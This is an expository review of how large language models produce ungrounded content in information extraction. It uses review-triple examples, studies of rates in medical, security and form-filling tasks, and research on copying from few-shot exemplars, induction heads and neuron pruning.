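# Ungrounded output when language models extract information: the effect of few-shot examples and of chain-of-thought prompting

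## What counts as ungrounded content in information extraction?

Information extraction turns free text, such as a news report, a permit application or a customer review, into structured records that another program can sort, count and compare. The records may list the people and places in the text, the relations between them, the events, or the writer's opinions. *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats these as the four main branches of the field. Older extraction systems mostly marked stretches of the input. Such a system could mark the wrong words, but it could not return words that were absent. A large language model writes its answer piece by piece, and nothing in that procedure confines it to the input, so it can return a record whose content appears nowhere in the text.

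Customer reviews show the problem well because the records are so small. Each record is a *triple* of aspect, opinion and sentiment. The *aspect* is the feature of a product or service being judged, such as price or battery life. The *opinion* is the phrase in which the reviewer judges it, and the *sentiment* is whether that judgement is positive, negative or neutral. From "the soup was cold", a system should extract soup, cold, negative. *Knowing What, How and Why* (2019) introduced the extraction of all three parts at once, on the reasoning that a useful record should show what the reviewer is judging, how they feel about it and why.

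A *schema* specifies which fields each record has and which values a field may take. Some schemas allow any phrase from the review as an aspect, while others require the model to choose from a fixed list of labels. *Evaluating Span Extraction in Generative Paradigm* (2024) distinguishes "aspect terms", which are normally words in the text, from "aspect categories", which come from a predefined set. A category can be correct even if the reviewer never used the word.

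### A laptop review and three records

Nie and Sun (2025), in *HADSF*, built a system that extracts triples from reviews in order to predict the ratings customers will give. Among the sample outputs in their comparison of prompts is one for a laptop. The reviewer calls the machine "incredibly fast and lightweight", complains that the battery life is too short for long hours of work, and finds the price "a bit high for its features". LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, returned these records:

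| Aspect | Opinion | Sentiment score | Basis in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| price | "Good quality for price" | 1 | none |
| performance | "incredibly fast" | 1 | the same words |
| price | "and the price feels a bit high" | 0 | the same words |

The model's output included the phrase "Good quality for price", but the review contained nothing like it. Nie and Sun classify the phrase as a hallucination and attribute it to flawed worked examples in the prompt. They published the review and the output but not the prompt, so in this case readers can confirm that the phrase is missing from the review but can't verify the cause.

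### Four different faults

An extracted item is *grounded* when the input text supports it, either word for word or by a faithful paraphrase, and *ungrounded* when it does not. Researchers often divide ungrounded content into intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination, which adds something the source does not contain. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with summaries of texts about Paris. Saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is intrinsic, while saying that Paris has Europe's largest rainforest is extrinsic. In the laptop record, "Good quality for price" is ungrounded on any reading. The reviewer did not say it, and it also conflicts with the reviewer's opinion that the price is high for the features. The record should be removed whichever type of hallucination it is.

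*Out-of-schema output* is an item whose label is not on the list the model was told to use. Suppose the list for the laptop holds only performance, battery life and price, and the model files "lightweight" under "weight". The reviewer did express that opinion, but the label is not allowed. A program can catch this fault by comparing labels with the list, without looking at the review. Nie and Sun count off-list aspects as a sign of hallucination, which makes sense for a system that depends on a fixed vocabulary. However, a faithful opinion under an unlisted label can then raise a hallucination score.

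A model can also find the right words but attach the wrong label or sentiment to them. In the last record of the table, the opinion about the price is in the review (with a stray "and" at the front) and the aspect fits, but the score is 0. Another of Nie and Sun's samples gives −1 to a complaint about the tiny knobs on a guitar pedal, and by that standard the price complaint should have got −1 too. One could argue that "a bit high" is mild enough to be neutral, though the reviewer introduces it after "However", alongside the complaint about the battery. Filing "incredibly fast" under battery life would similarly attach the wrong label to words that are in the review.

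Another type of error is *omission*. The output leaves out battery life and "lightweight". The battery complaint may well be the most useful part of the review for someone choosing a laptop. *HAD* (2025), an error classification designed for training hallucination detectors, treats omission as a separate type from "baseless information". This separation is sensible because a model can avoid baseless information by leaving things out. An empty list, for example, contains no ungrounded content but is useless.

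Han and colleagues manually sorted a model's extraction errors into seven types, four of which closely match this division: unmentioned spans, undefined types, incorrect types and missing spans. A span is a continuous stretch of text. Another type, "unannotated spans", covers phrases that the human annotators had not marked in the answer key, and these can be entirely faithful to the text. Simmering and Huoviala (2023), in *Large Language Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, give the example of a reviewer who wrote "It's fast, quiet, incredibly small and affordable". Models extracted the adjectives as aspects, and the scoring counted them as errors because the benchmark accepts only noun phrases. A low accuracy score therefore does not by itself show that a model made anything up.

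### True but ungrounded, listed but invented

Even if the laptop were good value and a hundred other buyers had praised it for that, "good quality for price" would still be ungrounded, because the record is supposed to contain what this reviewer wrote. A shop that counted the records to learn how many customers liked the price would include one who did not.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which covers agreement with the material the user supplied. Extraction is mainly a matter of faithfulness. Definitions of the older term "extrinsic hallucination" vary. Huang and colleagues apply it to statements that neither the source nor outside knowledge can verify, which would exclude a true addition. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses the term more broadly,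 noting that extrinsic hallucinations often contain accurate information from outside the source. The broader usage suits extraction better, since a true fact from elsewhere corrupts the record just as a false one does.

The schema does not prevent ungrounded values here either. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) had models fill in fixed fields from regulatory documents. For two of the fields, mean and peak annual flow, every model scored zero on F1, which combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of correct values that the model found. The paper reports that models produced plausible values when the information was absent, and it attributes the zeros to this, though a model that left both fields blank could also score zero. A program that checks only the format will accept a record with a valid field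 name and a plausible but ungrounded number. It would also accept "Good quality for price" wherever "price" is an allowed aspect.

### When the reviewer only implies the aspect

The remaining record in the table lists "incredibly fast" under "performance", a word that does not appear in the review. The record looks harmless, but the model may have invented the label.

People often imply an aspect without naming it. *A Comprehensive Overview of Recommender System and Sentiment Analysis* (2021) gives the example "The camera is expensive", which readers understand to be about price although the word never appears. When models returned "speed" and "performance" for the sentence "It is extremely fast and never lags", Simmering and Huoviala classified them as "made up terms" because the benchmark's rules excluded implied aspects. They also note that market researchers might want such labels. One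 of their prompts forbade implicit aspects and another requested them, so the same answer would have been wrong under one prompt and correct under the other.

Newer work has not settled on one convention. *Dependency Reasoning for Aspect Sentiment Quadruple Prediction* (2026) uses a prompt in which the model writes "NULL" when it finds no aspect term connected to an opinion, as the human annotators did for *Measuring Your ASTE Models in The Wild* (2023). *MASTE* (2026) instead requires the model to copy the opinion exactly, including any typing errors. These rules about form make checking easier. A model that breaks them has failed to follow an instruction, but it has not necessarily added anything the reviewer didn't say.

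A faithful paraphrase counts as grounded, so "speed" for "extremely fast" is grounded. It is a borderline case because somebody has to judge whether the paraphrase is faithful, and a paraphrase can stretch the meaning of the source. In a sample that Nie and Sun present as faithful, the reviewer of a musical instrument writes that "it sang beautifully and had a nice feeling". The model reasonably files the singing under "sound quality", but it files the nice feeling under "design". The reviewer may have meant the design, but could as easily have meant how the instrument felt to play.

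### Three ways to ask for the records

A *prompt* is the text a user gives the model. In *direct prompting*, also called zero-shot prompting, it holds the instructions and the review, and nothing else. For a shortened version of the laptop review, a direct prompt could look like this:

```
List the opinions in the review as [aspect, opinion, sentiment].
Allowed aspects: performance, portability, battery life, price,
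sound, durability.
Sentiment: 1 positive, 0 neutral, -1 negative.
Copy each opinion from the review. If there are none, return [].
```

Review: Incredibly fast and lightweight. Battery life too short,
price a bit high.
Records:
```

A good answer would have four records: "incredibly fast" under performance and "lightweight" under portability, each scored 1, and "too short" under battery life and "a bit high" under price, each scored −1. The permission to return an empty list is important because, without it, a model has no correct answer for a review that contains no opinions.

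*Few-shot prompting* keeps all of this and adds one or more *exemplars*, worked examples that each consist of a sample input and the output wanted for it. They go between the instructions and the new review:

```
Review: The headphones sound great, but the cable broke in a week.
Records: [sound, "sound great", 1],
[durability, "the cable broke in a week", -1]
```

The exemplar shows the model the format, how long an opinion should be, and what to do with a complaint. It also adds an aspect list, opinions and scores to the prompt that have nothing to do with the laptop. If "sound great" turned up among the laptop's records, it would be ungrounded even though the words are in the prompt, because a record has to be supported by the review the model is supposed to extract from.

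In *chain-of-thought prompting* the user asks the model to write out reasoning steps before its answer. The addition to the direct prompt can be short:

```
Work step by step before you answer. First find every phrase that
expresses a judgement. Then match each phrase to an allowed aspect.
Then decide its sentiment. Give the records last.
```

The prompt in *Dependency Reasoning for Aspect Sentiment Quadruple Prediction* follows much the same order. For the laptop, the model might write the four phrases, link "lightweight" to portability, and then produce the list.

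A prompt can use exemplars, written reasoning, or both. Han and colleagues used both by inserting a short explanation into each exemplar, between the sample sentence and its answer. One sample sentence is only a line of football scores that begins "Rapid Wien". The explanation uses general knowledge to identify this as the club SK Rapid Wien. The answer then labels "Rapid Wien" an organization, and the extracted name is still grounded because it is copied from the line. Whether an extraction is grounded therefore depends only on the final records.

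Some models, called *reasoning models*, have learned in training to write out long reasoning before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. One example is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers have also trained smaller models to do the same, using text that DeepSeek-R1 generated. Even with the direct prompt above, a reasoning model can produce a long stretch of reasoning before the first record.

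## How common is ungrounded content, and where does it come from besides the examples?

Published rates of ungrounded content in extraction range from about one item in a thousand to every answer a model gives. Most of that variation comes from what the researchers counted and which texts they gave the models. Models seldom produce ungrounded content when the text contains the requested information, but some invent a value every time when the information is missing and the output format doesn't allow "not stated".

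### Made-up terms in customer reviews

The most detailed counts for customer reviews date from 2023 and cover models that are long out of date. Simmering and Huoviala gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time, 1,572 test sentences from laptop and restaurant reviews and asked for every aspect together with its sentiment. They then categorized the *false positives*, the returned pairs that did not match the human annotators' answers. One category, "made up terms", held aspects that do not appear in the sentence. The last column below is calculated from their counts by dividing made-up terms by everything the model returned, right or wrong.

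| Model | Pairs returned | False positives | Made-up terms | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2,102 | 676 | 34 | 1.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2,328 | 752 | 9 | 0.4% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned (shortest prompt) | 2,276 | 367 | 2 | 0.1% |

That is about one pair in 60 for GPT-3.5 and one in 260 for GPT-4. The same 34 terms make up 5% of GPT-3.5's errors, a figure easily mistaken for how often the model invents terms.

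The remaining errors, 95% of GPT-3.5's and 99% of GPT-4's, involved words that were in the sentence. More than half of the false positives (346 for GPT-3.5 and 415 for GPT-4) were terms that the annotators had left unmarked, often because the terms broke a rule, such as that only nouns count. In 154 cases for each model, the term was too long or too short. For example, GPT-4 returned "Mini's body" where the answer key had only "body". In the rest, the sentiment was wrong. GPT-3.5 labeled several computer accessories as positive, although the reviewer had only listed them as things needed for work.

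The count of made-up terms is also an imperfect measure of grounding. It can be too high because it includes fair paraphrases, such as "speed" for "extremely fast". It also leaves out invented opinions, such as "Good quality for price", because it covers only aspects; the task did not ask for opinion phrases.

*Fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on labelled examples of a particular task, almost eliminated the made-up terms. Simmering and Huoviala fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on several thousand of the benchmark's own training sentences, in three versions with different prompts, and each version produced exactly two made-up terms. The untuned GPT-3.5 seems not to have learned from the instruction to copy aspects word for word, and training on thousands of answers that do copy them teaches this much more effectively. However, the F1 scores calculated from the published counts match those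 of runs in which the untuned models had six exemplars in the prompt and the fine-tuned models had none. The untuned models' counts of 34 and 9 therefore do not show what they would do without exemplars, and the comparison with the fine-tuned model changes the prompt as well as the training.

Šmíd, Přibáň and Král (2025), in *LLaMA-Based Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, found even less invented content. They fine-tuned open-weight models from the LLaMA 2 family, mostly on tasks that include opinion phrases, and checked the best model's output for 100 random test samples from each of eight datasets. They found no aspect or opinion words that were absent from the text. With no cases in about 800 samples, the true rate for that model on those benchmarks is probably below 0.4% of samples. The model's most frequent error was an imprecise opinion phrase, such as "mild" where the reviewer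 wrote "too mild", which uses only words from the review but loses the complaint.

This reassuring result applies only to the fine-tuned model. Without fine-tuning, the same model's average F1 fell from 65 to 30 with ten exemplars in the prompt and to 17 with none, and the manual check did not cover those runs. Nie and Sun's comparison of small and large models, discussed below, suggests that model size also matters.

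### Medical texts and security reports

*Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (Li and Zhu, 2026) tested an old model, gpt-3.5-turbo. Medical experts judged 200 samples per task on whether each response followed the instructions, drew on the input and kept to the permitted labels. Between 82% and 89% of samples passed, depending on the dataset.

A sample could fail because of either an invented phrase or out-of-schema output, so the other 11% to 18% is not a hallucination rate. The figure also counts whole samples, which often contain several items, so the share of ungrounded items is probably much lower. On the dataset for relations between medical entities, 83% of samples passed but the model's F1 was 9.9 out of 100, so most of its wrong answers there evidently used the text and the permitted labels.

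The best measurement on current models comes from security research. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) had language models extract hacker groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from full-length reports on computer intrusions. The study mainly tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, two low-cost Chinese models. Both found most of the items in the answer key but also returned many that were not in it. GLM-5.3-Flash returned about 15 vulnerability identifiers per report, while the key had at most two.

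Qian took a sample of 360 returned items and had two other language models label them, with a third to settle disagreements. After weighting to represent the full output, the results were:

| What the returned item was | Share |
|---|---|
| A background mention, unrelated to this intrusion | 65.6% |
| Relevant to the intrusion but missing from the answer key | 19.9% |
| In the answer key | 12.7% |
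| Without support in the text | 1.2% |
| Unclear or attached to the wrong thing | 0.6% |

Qian describes the 1.2% as a share of false positives, but the categories include items that matched the key, and leaving those out raises the share to about 1.4%. The share is also a lower bound, because the program that searched the reports for each item accepted loose matches. No human has yet checked the labels. Qian also ran OpenAI's more capable GPT-6.1-Sol as a comparison, outside this sample. A search of the reports found a textual source for 99.7% of the vulnerability identifiers that this model wrongly returned.

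Qian's conclusion that the models' problem is not one of faithfulness is right about invented names, but whether it holds for other content depends on what a record is taken to mean. If a record only lists a group that the report mentions, a background mention is enough to ground it. If the record means that the group carried out this attack, and the report names the group only in connection with an earlier one, the record is ungrounded. The same error can occur with reviews. A customer may write that their old laptop had a wonderful screen, and a model may file "wonderful" under the new laptop's screen. On this stricter reading, ungrounded content is the most common failure in Qian's data, and checking whether the extracted words appear in the text would miss nearly all of it.

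### Rewording and abstraction

A model that generates text can replace the source's words with its own even when its prompt contains no examples. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021) reported an early case in *Aspect Sentiment Quad Prediction as Paraphrase Generation*. They fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, to turn each review sentence into a sentence with a fixed pattern, such as "Food quality is bad because pasta is over-cooked". A program then extracted the aspect, opinion and sentiment from that sentence. At each step the model chose the most probable next word or piece of a word from its entire vocabulary. The review influenced those probabilities, but a near-synonym of the reviewer's word could still be the most probable. In one opinion phrase, the reviewer had written "expected" and the model wrote "thought".

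Zhang and colleagues note that the two might seem similar to a human reader, but their scoring required an exact match. In 100 sentences from each of two datasets, they found that such errors, counted together with labels from outside the permitted list, made up only a small part of the total. Šmíd and colleagues looked for the same fault four years later and found none. Their prompt told the model to use exact matches from the review, and their training data also used exact matches.

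Abstraction replaces the particular words with a more general term or a standard name. The current models in Qian's study do this with attack techniques. One report had the words "malicious hyperlink in the email attachment", and the model returned "Spearphishing Link", the standard name in a widely used catalogue of attacks. Mainly because of such names, only 24% of the items extracted by GLM-5.3-Flash, 37% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 40% of those by GPT-6.1-Sol passed a strict comparison with their evidence sentences.

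Most of these failures are presumably harmless, and an analyst may well prefer the standard name. But a standard name can add meaning. "Spearphishing" refers to a deceptive message aimed at a chosen target. The quoted words don't indicate that the attackers chose one, so the name is grounded only if the rest of the report does.

### Facts recalled from training

Language models learn many facts in training, and they can add one to a record when the text supplies only part of what the record needs. The clearest example comes from *Ghost Entities*, Scidonia's account of its own test. The company had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 extract relations from the Wikipedia article on large language models and cite the phrase that supported each one. One cited phrase contained the paper title "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", and GPT-5.4 returned a relation naming Tom B. Brown as the author. Brown is the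 paper's first author, but the phrase did not mention him.

An authorship relation needs a person and a work. The phrase supplied only the work, but Brown's name very likely appeared alongside that title in the training data, which made the name a probable continuation. General knowledge therefore supplied the extracted value itself, whereas with "Rapid Wien" it only helped to classify a name that was in the text. A fact-checker would accept Brown's name because the answer is true. The same behavior could do harm where a document gives a different author or an older company name and the model substitutes the version from its training data.

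The company's examples are more useful than its rates because it judged each item only against the phrase the model had cited, so an item could fail even though another sentence in the article supported it. The name "Claude" is among the "unsupported" entities from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the article does contain it. Wikipedia also prints authors' names in its reference lists, so some of the authors may have been in the article.

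A cleaner test would use facts that a model cannot have memorised. *Beyond Known Facts* (2026) sets up such a test by running the same extraction system on facts from 2022 and on facts from 2026 that the model has not seen. The hypothesis is that the system will do worse on the new facts. A drop in accuracy would suggest that part of the system's apparent reading skill comes from memory. It would not measure how often the output is ungrounded, because a fact can be both in the model's memory and in the text.

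### Fields that demand a value

Extraction prompts usually include a form, and the form may have fields for information that the text does not contain, such as the flow figures missing from the hydropower documents. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured how far the form itself causes models to invent values.

Usman wrote 40 social-media posts that came with counts of likes and replies but without the replies, then asked thirteen models how people were reacting. Any specific answer had to be an invention. Each model answered the same question in three formats. The first was ordinary prose. The second was a form in which every field accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value. The third was a form that required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction, and offered no way to decline. These are the shares of answers with invented content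 for six of the models:

| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The effect of the form is clearest in GPT-5.5. When it answered in prose, it almost always said it had no evidence, and when the form let it decline to answer, it always did. When the fields were required, it invented an answer 40 times out of 40. The post and the question stayed the same, so the form must have caused the difference.

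Usman's claim that the form causes hallucination holds very well for GPT-5.5 but only partly for the other models. All nine open-weight models reached 100% with required fields, but eight of them had already invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the form could not raise their rates much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with a form than without one. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% on the strictest form because it refused to fill it in and wrote an explanation, which a program expecting a form would treat as a crash.

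A second set of inputs shows which fields a model is most likely to make up. Usman wrote 20 customer-support tickets with details such as priority and number of earlier contacts, but with no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 had to give the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a quotation. It invented a sentiment in all 20 tickets, complaints in 3 and a quotation in none. The sentiment field accepted only values from a list, none of which meant "unknown", whereas the quotation field accepted free text, so the model could write "no quote available". When Usman supplied the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

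Review extraction has the same weakness, because the sentiment options are normally positive, neutral and negative. A customer who mentions that a laptop has a 15-inch screen has expressed no opinion about it, but a required sentiment field would still need a value. "Neutral" then has to cover both a lukewarm opinion and no opinion.

Adding an "insufficient evidence" option is a simple precaution that worked for GPT-5.5, but it may do nothing for a small model. Usman also ran five open-weight models with software that restricts every output to the permitted format, which included the option. In 200 answers, the models never chose it for the sentiment, the themes or the reaction. They were able to produce the words, because they chose the option 12 times for a less important field, the level of controversy. When fields were required, an explicit instruction not to infer sentiment also failed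 for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, though it worked completely for Microsoft's phi-4. That test used only ten answers per model.

These percentages come from a test in which no question has an answer, whereas ordinary documents leave only some fields blank. It is harder to say how often models fill those blanks. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, say the characteristic failure on crowded forms is inventing a value for a blank field. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in an unrelated benchmark also called *ExtractBench*, distinguish invented values from omitted ones by comparing the output with an answer key that marks empty fields. Both benchmarks' headline scores combine invented values with other mistakes. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that 99.97% of GPT-5.4's outputs were valid JSON, the usual format for such forms, but only 48.6%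 were correct throughout. Invented values account for an unknown part of that gap, alongside misread and missing ones.

Llama 3.2 3B, in the last row of the table, also produced "Good quality for price" for Nie and Sun's laptop review. Its results in Usman's test show that it readily produces ungrounded content. But the laptop review did contain an opinion about the price, which the model also extracted, so an empty field does not obviously explain the extra record. Copying from an exemplar is still a plausible explanation.

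## Why would a model copy from the examples in its prompt?

A model can copy from an example in its prompt because it receives the example and the new review as one continuous text, and because training on ordinary text rewards repeating patterns that have already appeared. Researchers have shown this copying many times in small and mid-sized models, but mostly on classification tasks or artificial puzzles. It is less certain how much of the ungrounded content in extracted records comes from the examples.

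### One text and one probability

The words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes are called *tokens*, and the probability of each new token depends on all the text so far. The probability of a whole answer y, made of tokens t1, t2, t3 and so on, is therefore a product:

```
p(y | I, E, x) = p(t1 | I, E, x)
               × p(t2 | I, E, x, t1)
               × p(t3 | I, E, x, t1, t2) × ...
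```

Here I is the instruction, E is the set of exemplars and x is the review to extract from. In direct prompting E is empty and everything else stays the same. *In-context learning* means that a model picks up a task from the text to the right of the bar, without any change to the model itself.

The formula has no term that limits the answer to words from x. In the earlier prompt with the headphones exemplar, "sound great" has some probability of appearing in the laptop's records, just as "incredibly fast" does. The probability of "sound great" is normally low, because the model has learned how lists of separate items usually continue. The word "Review:" before each input and the instruction to copy opinions from the review lower it further. But both are only more text to the right of the bar, so they can't make it zero. A developer who wants to guarantee that the answer uses only words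 from x has to add a rule outside the model.

Other text in the prompt can have the same effect as exemplars. The extraction prompt in Nie and Sun's system also lists aspects that the same customer has mentioned before and aspects that other customers have mentioned about the same product. If earlier buyers discussed the price, the word "price" is already in the prompt when the model starts on the new review.

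### What an exemplar conveys

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) cites earlier research that found three properties of exemplars have a large effect on performance: the set of possible labels, the kind of input, and the format that pairs inputs with outputs. In extraction, an exemplar also shows how many records to return.

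All of this is useful, but it can also leak into an answer. The headphones exemplar shows the model that "sound" and "durability" are aspects people comment on. A model might then file a remark about a laptop's quiet fan under "sound" when the reviewer meant it as praise of the cooling. The exemplar has two records and the laptop review has four opinions, so a model that copied the number of records would leave out two opinions. If a review had only one opinion, the model would have to invent a second to match.

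When exemplars are chosen at random, it matters surprisingly little whether they pair each input with the right answer. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 16 random exemplars for each test item. Its accuracy across six datasets of reviews and tweets averaged 67.9%, and 67.4% when they replaced the exemplars' labels with random ones. GPT-J seems to have used the exemplars mostly as a description of what the inputs and answers look like.

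Based on that evidence, a wrong example would do little harm, but Lyu and colleagues also found a condition under which the label matters a lot.

### The copying effect

When an exemplar closely resembles the new input, the model tends to repeat that exemplar's label. Lyu and colleagues call this the *copying effect*. In their illustration, the model classifies the review "This may be a really cool player, but it's not worth the price" as "great" or "terrible". One of the three exemplars in the prompt is "This player is not worth any price". If the label on that exemplar is changed from "great" to "terrible" and the other two exemplars are left unchanged, the model's answer also changes from "great" to "terrible".

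To measure the effect, they put an exact copy of the test review among the examples, sometimes with the right label and sometimes with the wrong one, and counted how often the model gave the copy's label. The reviews were of consumer products. The second model, GPT-NeoX, has 20 billion parameters.

| Label on the identical exemplar | GPT-J repeated it | GPT-NeoX repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.8% | 94.2% |
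| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The first row is weak evidence of copying, because GPT-J labelled 84.4% of these reviews correctly with ordinary exemplars and so would often have been right even if it ignored the copy. The second row is much stronger evidence, because the mislabelled copy raised the share of reviews GPT-J labelled wrongly from about 16% to 74%.

These figures come from a scoring method that compares how probable the review is after each label, instead of how probable each label is after the review. A review that has already appeared after the word "great" is more probable after "great" the second time. In extraction, the model writes the records after reading the review, so the rates could be quite different.

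Many systems search a collection for exemplars that resemble the new input, because similar exemplars usually raise accuracy. Few people would include the test review itself, but a laptop review would come with other laptop reviews, some of which would praise the price. If Lyu and colleagues' result carries over, similar exemplars also raise the risk of copying.

They also tested ways to build exemplars when none have been labelled. The simplest, finding sentences similar to the test review and giving them random labels, lowered GPT-J's accuracy on the product reviews to 62.1%, from 73.2% with no exemplars. They then applied two remedies. They replaced each similar sentence with the one next to it in its source document, which keeps the topic but not the wording, and they replaced the labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great". With both changes, accuracy rose to 80.1%.

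The first remedy could also work for extraction, but the second looks risky. In Lyu and colleagues' test, the software compared only the permitted labels, so the model could not answer "good". In extraction, the model writes the label itself, so an exemplar with "cost" in place of "price" would make out-of-schema output more likely.

### Induction heads

A known mechanism explains part of the copying. For each token, a language model's *attention heads* give weights to the earlier tokens and bring information forward from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns. If token A came before token B earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, these heads make B more probable. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they make "sat" more probable.

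It takes two heads in different layers of the model:

1. The first head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of B now holds a trace of A.
2. When A appears again, the second head gives a high weight to positions that hold a trace of A, which leads it to B.
3. The second head copies B forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The model needs two layers because B and the second A initially share no information, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. The heads learn to do this during ordinary training. Olsson and colleagues found that they appear early, at about the same time as the model gets sharply better at using earlier text. Training would favor them because names, technical terms and turns of phrase recur in most documents, so predicting a repeat is often correct.

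The rule works for any A and B. In an extraction prompt, A could be the characters that open a price record and B the first word of an exemplar's opinion. Olsson and colleagues also suggest that some heads apply a looser version, in which the earlier text only resembles the current text and the predicted continuation resembles the earlier one. That would fit the copying effect well, since a similar exemplar is enough to trigger it. They had strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models, but they describe their evidence for large models as medium in strength and correlational.

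Crosbie and Shutova later tested larger models by disabling heads. In one task, Llama-3-8B had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. With ten exemplars, it was right 91.3% of the time. After they disabled the 1% of heads that behaved most like induction heads, accuracy fell to 59.7%, close to chance. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers lowered it only to 85.9%. On ordinary language tasks, disabling the induction heads removed most of the benefit of exemplars.

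In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) dispute the usual interpretation of such results. They compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". The two groups overlap in behavior, so disabling one partly disables the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled induction heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads did. Disabling function vector heads reduced accuracy far more.

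Yin and Steinhardt's largest model had 7 billion parameters, so the disagreement over Crosbie and Shutova's bigger models is not quite settled. But Yin and Steinhardt's control is good, and it makes the claim that induction heads are behind most few-shot learning hard to maintain. It doesn't undermine the simpler claim that these heads repeat literal sequences, which is the relevant claim for ungrounded content.

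The function vector heads may also contribute to copying. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the heads with the most influence on the task attend most strongly to the output tokens of each exemplar. In extraction, those tokens are the exemplar's own aspects and opinions, which should stay out of the answer. It is not known whether this makes leaks more likely.

### Removing the neurons behind copying

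If particular parts of a model promote copying, switching them off should reduce it. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, tried this with individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model. They counted an answer as copied if it was wrong and matched the answer to one of the examples in the prompt. Their basic task was counting vowels. A prompt gives "New York" with the answer 2 and "Lyon" with the answer 1, then asks about "Florida". The right answer is 3, and a model that copies would output 2 or 1.

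They collected prompts on which a model copied. They raised each neuron's weight from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and estimated how much the neuron shifted probability between the right answer and the answers in the examples. They then set the weights of the neurons most responsible for copying to zero. They chose the layer and the share of neurons to remove (between 1% and 10%) based on accuracy on further vowel-counting prompts, then ran the pruned model on other tasks.

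The gains were largest with a single exemplar. OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, converted letters to upper case with 24% accuracy before pruning and 51% after. Removing the same share of neurons at random gave 23%, so the gain depended on which neurons were removed. With four exemplars, pruning raised accuracy from 92% to 97%. However, when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, pruning made the same model slightly less accurate if the prompt had two or more exemplars.

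The control was less convincing for GPT2-Small. On the same upper-case task with one exemplar, pruning random neurons raised accuracy from 24% to 34%, while targeted pruning raised it to 53%. So some of the improvement came from removing neurons, regardless of which ones.

The definition of copying also works better for some tasks than for others. If a model answers "1" for "Florida", an exemplar may well be the source. In sentiment classification with two labels, exemplars usually show both labels, so every wrong answer counts as copied. In extraction, the definition would fit opinion phrases best. If a model wrongly extracted "good quality for price" and an exemplar contained that exact phrase, the match would be strong evidence of copying, since few unrelated errors would produce the same four words.

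A more basic problem with using this method for extraction is that a good extraction system has to copy opinions word for word from the review. Ali and colleagues' tasks don't show whether the neurons they prune promote copying from exemplars alone or from any earlier text. In the second case, pruning them could make a model paraphrase the review more often.

### Copying a pattern or applying a rule

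The older experiments leave open whether newer models still behave this way. In October 2026, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, reported a test of 17 models in which copying and following the prompt lead to different answers. This is a shorter prompt of the same kind, with different made-up words:

```
small tiv = tiv-ka
big lorn = lorn-esh
one pell = pell-um
many grut = grut-ri
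small one fask = fask-ka-um
small many dov = dov-ka-ri
big one neb = neb-esh-um
big many wug =
```

The first four lines define an ending for each word, so the right answer is "wug-esh-ri". The most similar example is "big one neb", and a model that copies the endings from that example would answer "wug-esh-um". Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of these two answers. Six models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between.

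Size does not explain which models copy. Pythia-12B, an open research model, gave the copied answer 80%, while Qwen3-1.7B, a more recent Alibaba model about a seventh the size, gave it 9%. For Qwen3-8B the figure rounded to zero. Five of the six copying models belong to the Pythia family, so the figure of "about a third of models" reflects the researchers' choice of models as much as it reflects models in general.

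These percentages also overstate how often a model would write the copied answer. Pythia-410M had the strongest preference for it, at 91%, but wrote it only 13% of the time when generating freely. It usually stopped after one ending. Pythia-12B wrote the copied answer in 47% of cases and the right one in 3%.

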